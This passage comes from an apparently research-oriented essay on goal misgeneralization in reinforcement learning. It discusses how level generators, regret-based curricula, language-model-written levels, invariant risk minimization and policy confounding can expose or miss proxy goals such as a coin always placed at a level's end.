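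This reply is plausible, and DiCode already keeps most of the reward fixed. But its prompt tells the language model to avoid "sideways" robustness unless it clearly helps the agent progress through the game. Moving a coin without making the level harder is a sideways change, so DiCode discourages the levels that would break a location proxy. That instruction would be easy to rewrite, but nobody seems to have tested the effect.

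Regret would be a better filter than interestingness if the estimates were accurate. A mouse that ignores displaced cheese has high regret even if the maze looks dull. But regret is hard to compare between tasks with different rewards. One OMNI-EPIC task gives 100 points for completion and another gives 10, so the first could have higher regret only because its rewards are larger. A fixed reward would solve that problem, but not the errors in regret estimates that Mead and colleagues found. DiCode's learnability score doesn't solve this either, because it ignores levels that the agent always fails.

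The closest existing system to one that asks for counterexamples is WEDGE, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, tested on agents that search simulated houses for an object. It works as follows:

1. A language model compares 15 successful attempts with 15 failures and proposes a measurable feature that might explain the difference. One such feature is how much of the route the agent travels before the target comes into view.
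2. The system checks the feature against all the recorded attempts and selects the one with the largest gap in success rates.
3. It moves the target, changes the starting point or builds a new layout to create levels where the agent is likely to struggle. The task stays the same.
4. The agent attempts each new level five times, and the system keeps the levels where it succeeds two or three times.

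After one round of training on these levels, one agent's success rate rose from 82.1% to 85.4%. Training on the same number of levels chosen only because the agent often failed them raised it to 82.4%. The researchers didn't tell the language model what each agent's weakness was, which is encouraging for detecting proxy goals. If an agent had missed a few coins placed away from the end of a level, a system like WEDGE might identify the coin's position as the cause.

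However, WEDGE needs failures to compare. If every coin is at the end of its level, an agent that runs right has no failures that could reveal its proxy. The language model also has to build its features from measurements the researchers supplied, such as path length, the number of rooms and whether the target is visible, so it could miss a proxy that depends on something else.

Another problem is that step 4 would drop most levels where a reliable proxy-seeking agent finds the coin only by accident. If the agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that the system keeps the level is 10p²(1 − p)². This is 62.5% when p is one half, but only about 2% when p is 5%. WEDGE drops levels that the agent always fails because they rarely provide successful attempts to learn from. A designer could instead check that the level is solvable by running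 a separate program that seeks the coin.

Language models can write good counterexamples when they are given the wrong behavior. In Rajan's audit, a useful new test had to accept the correct solution and reject a particular wrong one, much as a distinguishing level should reward the true goal and penalize the proxy. At first, 61.9% of the model-written tests rejected the correct solution. When the system ran each test on both solutions and kept only those that met both conditions, it found usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong solutions. This filtering requires a known wrong solution, which a designer who hasn't noticed a proxy doesn't have.

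### Counting the levels

The most direct test would be to count how many distinguishing levels a language model writes when nobody names the proxy. Researchers could give it the code of a maze game, a description of the true goal and a few ordinary levels, all with the cheese in the corner. They would keep the reward in a separate file that the language model couldn't change, then ask for 1,000 new levels with each of four prompts:

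- OMNI-EPIC's request for interesting tasks, followed by its filter.
- The same request without the filter.
- A request for small changes to the level that leave the goal the same.
- A request that names the corner proxy and asks for levels that break it.

A program could then check each level, counting it as distinguishing if the cheese is reachable and a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there loses more than C. Comparing the first two prompts would show how much the filter removes. If the last prompt produced many distinguishing levels and the third produced few, that would show that the language model can write them but rarely does so unless asked.

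The researchers should use unfamiliar games, because current language models were probably trained on text about CoinRun and its coin. Someone who hasn't seen the prompts should choose which features to hold fixed, including colors and ratios as well as positions. A language model might move the cheese unprompted but rarely reverse the ratio of keys to chests.

Checking even 1,000 levels could be useful. If none were distinguishing, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true share was below about 0.3%. That would be too low for domain randomization, which needed about 10% in Cheese in the Corner. But ACCEL with exact regret succeeded when only 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing, and ruling out a share that small would take about 300,000 levels.

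In a second stage, the language model would also write the reward, and the researchers would compare it with their own on every distinguishing level. They could then train one policy on each set of levels, using first the model's rewards and then their own. If the policy learned to seek the cheese only with the researchers' rewards, the generator would be producing the right levels with the wrong reward.

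## Whether designers must foresee the proxy

Designers can break a proxy without foreseeing it if they let the right feature vary for some other reason. For example, a designer who moves the cheese around just to make the mazes less repetitive still breaks the corner proxy. But if designers usually keep the important feature fixed until they suspect a proxy, searching for high-regret levels adds less than it seems to, because the designer had already solved most of the problem by letting the feature vary.

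### What the researchers already knew

The published tests support the case for foresight, because the researchers knew each proxy and built in the feature that would expose it. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a maze task with a location proxy as a way to cause goal misgeneralization on purpose. Langosco and colleagues built it, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues later made their own version.

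Supporters of regret-based training can reply that the training methods didn't use this knowledge, so they would have run the same way on a generator designed with no proxy in mind.

Designers who follow ordinary habits may or may not build a generator that can express the levels that break a proxy goal. Procgen's original Maze generator varied the cheese's location, while its CoinRun generator always put the coin at the end of the level. Two games are too few to show which outcome is more common.

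### Varying many features independently

The best argument that designers need not foresee the proxy is that varying features independently breaks correlations nobody has identified. Suppose a level has k features with two possible values each, such as a light or dark floor and a target on the left or right. If the generator picks each value independently at random, it can produce all 2^k combinations. If one feature's value always determines another's, it can produce only half of them, however large k is.

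| Features (k) | Pairs of features | Combinations if all vary independently | Combinations if one pair always matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 |

With 20 features, the generator with the tied pair still produces more than half a million kinds of level, but none of them separates that pair. A large number of levels is therefore no evidence that a generator can break a particular proxy.

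If each feature is set by an independent coin flip, any two features differ on about half of all levels, so an agent that follows the wrong one will often fail. Two features are perfectly tied if they always match or always differ, and a small sample of levels usually breaks every such tie. The chance that a given pair is perfectly tied across n levels is 2^(1 − n). With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs, but the chance that at least one is still perfectly tied after 30 levels is less than 1 in 100,000.

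This argument covers only the features that the generator varies. If a 101st feature stays fixed, independent variation in the other 100 does not separate it from the goal. Independent variation also destroys useful correlations, such as the tendency of plants to grow near a cave's exit.

Complicated proxies are harder to expose. Suppose the proxy and the true goal call for different behavior only when m particular features each take one particular value. The share of levels that distinguish them is then 2^(−m), which is 25% for two features and about 0.1% for ten. For 17 features it is less than 1 in 100,000, lower than any positive share that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested.

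A curriculum can help most in such cases, because the generator can produce the corrective levels but rarely does. Jiang makes the point more generally that as a design space grows, random sampling can become much less likely to produce the levels that are useful for learning. Designers who routinely let many features vary may therefore need less foresight but a better way to search for useful levels.

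### What broad task spaces still hold fixed

Two large task spaces show what stays fixed when designers aim for breadth without a particular proxy in mind. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a space of three-dimensional games for up to three players. Its worlds vary in layout, lighting and object positions. Even a 9 × 9-tile world has more than 10^16 possible layouts.

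XLand also varies the goals, building them from about 200 simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent. These conditions can be combined into more than 10^37 different two-player games. Each player receives its goal along with its view of the world. An agent that always ran to the purple sphere would fail when its goal involved a yellow cube instead, so XLand breaks many simple proxies without anyone having to list them.

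Stooke and colleagues deliberately kept other things constant, including the controls, the observation format, the way players and gadgets move, and a limited set of building blocks. Movable objects come in four shapes and three colors: black, purple and yellow. An agent told to hold a purple sphere could therefore look for a purple one, or for any sphere that is neither black nor yellow. The two rules lead to the same behavior in every XLand world but would differ if someone added a green sphere. This hypothetical example shows that even 10^37 games can leave a goal ambiguous.

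*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) uses one reward rule for tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles. The agent controls motors and thrusters and must make a green shape touch a blue one but not a red one. Circles, polygons, joints and thrusters are the only building blocks, but they can represent walking robots, pinball and a lunar lander. Because the goal stays the same while nearly everything else changes, Kinetix seems well suited to breaking proxies.

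Its random generator still fixes some features. Every level has exactly one green and one blue shape, so "touch a blue shape" and "touch every blue shape" require the same behavior. The generator also discards any level that an agent could solve by doing nothing. This sensibly avoids trivial puzzles, but it means the agent never trains on a level where it should leave the motors off throughout. An agent that had learned to fire at least one motor in every level might push the green shape into a red one when it only had to wait. The language model Gopher made a similar mistake when it asked unnecessary questions.

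Matthews and colleagues tested their agents on 74 hand-designed levels. These levels follow the same rules as the randomly generated ones and lie within the range the generator can produce, so testing on them can't reveal a proxy that depends on something that is the same in every Kinetix level.

Kinetix also gives some reason to doubt that regret search works well in a broad space. In preliminary experiments, prioritized replay and ACCEL did no better than domain randomization. Matthews and colleagues measured skill rather than looking for proxies, but a designer who lets many features vary and leaves the rest to regret search would need the search to work in spaces this broad.

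### A parallel from supervised learning

Designers can't always set each feature independently, so they may have to combine levels from several sources, each with its own correlations. A theorem from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labeled examples, suggests how many sources they might need.

A program that learns to recognize cows in photographs may rely on the grass around them. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) is meant to prevent this by training on several data sources, called environments. It selects features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. If the link between cows and grass is stronger in some environments than in others, the best way to use grass will differ between them, and IRM should discard grass as a feature.

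Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyzed when this works. In their model, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two groups of features:

z_c ~ N(y · μ_c, σ_c² I) and z_e ~ N(y · μ_e, σ_e² I).

Here N is a normal distribution with the given mean and variance. The features in z_c, like the shape of a cow, have the same relation to the label in every environment. The features in z_e, like the grass, are linked to the label with a strength, μ_e, that differs between environments. Let d_e be the number of these unstable features and E the number of training environments. If the program receives a linear mixture of all the features, the best solution under IRM ignores the unstable ones if and only if E > d_e. Twenty unstable features would therefore require at least 21 environments.

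Suppose, for example, that two unstable features have equal variance. Their links to the label have strengths 1 and 3 in one environment, and 3 and 1 in another. Each feature is unstable by itself, but their sum has a strength of 4 in both environments, so it looks stable. In a third environment with strengths 1 and 1, the sum has a strength of 2, so IRM can reject it. Each new environment adds an equation that a misleading combination has to satisfy, and when there are more environments than unstable features, normally no combination satisfies every equation.

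The result assumes unlimited data from each environment, with every example labeled by the environment it came from. The environments must also differ enough from one another, since near-copies would add nothing new.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found a worse problem when the mixture is not linear. They constructed a classifier that ignores the unstable features on nearly all the training data but relies on them in environments sufficiently different from the training ones. With 100 unstable features, one version would use them on fewer than 4 in every million training examples. If the correlations reverse in a new environment, it can be wrong almost every time. The proof shows that such a classifier exists and nearly satisfies IRM's objective, but not that training will usually find it. To rule it out, the training environments would have to roughly cover the whole range of possible environments,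 and ordinary training should then work about as well as IRM.

More environments don't always help, either. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that IRM with a linear classifier can fail even with infinitely many environments. Experiments with IRM can also depend on foresight. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classification, deliberately varied the strength of the misleading correlations from one training set to the next, so the researchers had to know which correlations to vary.

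The parallel with level generators is limited, because an environment in the theorem is a whole data source rather than a single level. A designer who can vary every unstable feature independently of the goal needs only one source, since those features then carry no information about the goal. The theorem is more relevant to someone who combines levels from several existing games or scans of real buildings. They are likely to need more sources when the sources have more misleading features, but the exact threshold of d_e + 1 doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

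### Correlations that the agent creates

In reinforcement learning, an agent's behavior determines what it sees, so the agent can create a misleading correlation that is absent from the levels themselves. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this *policy confounding*. In one of the paper's mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and has to reach the goal of the same color at the far end. It can remember the signal along the way. With practice, the agent always takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. It can then forget the signal and choose the goal based on its own location alone.

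Suau and colleagues tested agents in a version of the maze with ice that pushed them from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only from its current policy's attempts, often went to the wrong goal. The generator had varied the signal, and nothing in the maze linked the signal to a path. The agents had created that link by always taking the same routes.

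A regret-based adversary that could choose only the signal would not have found this problem. The habit is optimal for both colors, so its regret is zero on every level the adversary can offer. An adversary that controlled a different parameter might expose such a habit. In another test, the agent had to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other, and it always started near the key. It learned to treat being near the door as a sign that it already had the key, and failed when it started there without the key. An adversary that could choose the starting cell would find high regret at once.

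Several general remedies work without anyone identifying the habit, but none is reliable. DQN, which also learns from stored experience, continued to do well in the icy maze when it stored 100,000 past steps but got worse when it stored only 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the failure in the icy maze, but random noise was not enough in the corridor.

In a follow-up, Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, considers how the learning algorithm weights rare experiences. Many algorithms train on the *advantage* of an action, which is its value minus the average value the agent expects in that situation. Suppose the network ignores the key and so treats "near the door with the key" and "near the door without it" as the same situation. Suau proves that the advantage of each case and action includes the factor

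1 − P,

where P is the probability of that case and action, given what the network can distinguish. If one combination makes up 99% of the agent's experience, its factor is 0.01, while a combination that makes up 1% has a factor of 0.99. Rare experiences that contradict the habit therefore count for more. In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped with unfamiliar routes, and agents trained directly on action values did not. But PPO normally uses advantages too, and it failed in the earlier tests. Suau found that details such as the batch size and the scaling of advantages can significantly change what the network learns to ignore.

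These habits differ somewhat from proxy goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish shortcuts in a policy from the shortcut reward functions involved in goal misgeneralization. The agent on the ice may still have been trying to match the signal but lost track of its color. Even so, the experiments show that a designer could vary every feature of the levels independently and still train an agent that relies on a false correlation. Suau and colleagues leave open how common this is in more realistic settings.

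### Finding ties in a generator's levels

Designers can look for ties before training by examining the levels a generator produces. *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator* (Smith and Whitehead, 2010) proposed *expressive range analysis*, in which a researcher generates many levels, scores each on two measures, and plots the scores as a heat map. Smith and Whitehead studied a generator for platform games, measuring how closely the platforms followed a straight line and how forgiving each level was. Empty areas in the plot show kinds of level the generator rarely or never produces, even if its code allows them.

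The weakness is that someone has to choose the measures. CoinRun's levels might look varied when plotted by height and number of obstacles. Including the coin's position would show every level at the same extreme, but a designer who thought to measure that would already be close to foreseeing the proxy. Stooke and colleagues analyzed XLand similarly, using measures such as the lengths of paths through a world and the competitiveness of a game. Those measures show variety but wouldn't reveal that spheres come in only three colors.

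A program could reduce the need for foresight by listing every variable in the level data that never changes and every pair that always changes together. Designers would then only have to recognize a suspicious entry on the list, which is easier than imagining one. The list might be long, since most constants are harmless, like the four outer walls around every XLand world. It would also omit features that nobody had recorded as variables.

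Such checks are harder when a generator accepts only a seed. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023) contrast these generators with environments whose parameters researchers can set directly. With seeds alone, researchers can control how many levels an agent trains on but not how those levels differ. They recommend combining procedural generation with controllable parameters to get both variety and precise tests.

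If a generator has a parameter for the coin's position, a researcher can run a trained agent twice on the same level, moving only the coin between runs. If the agent takes the same route both times, it is probably ignoring the coin. A new seed would also change the platforms and obstacles, so the cause of any difference would be unclear. A program could repeat this test for each parameter, one at a time, so nobody would need to guess the proxy first. The test would miss proxies that show up only when several parameters change together, and it couldn't check a feature that has no parameter.
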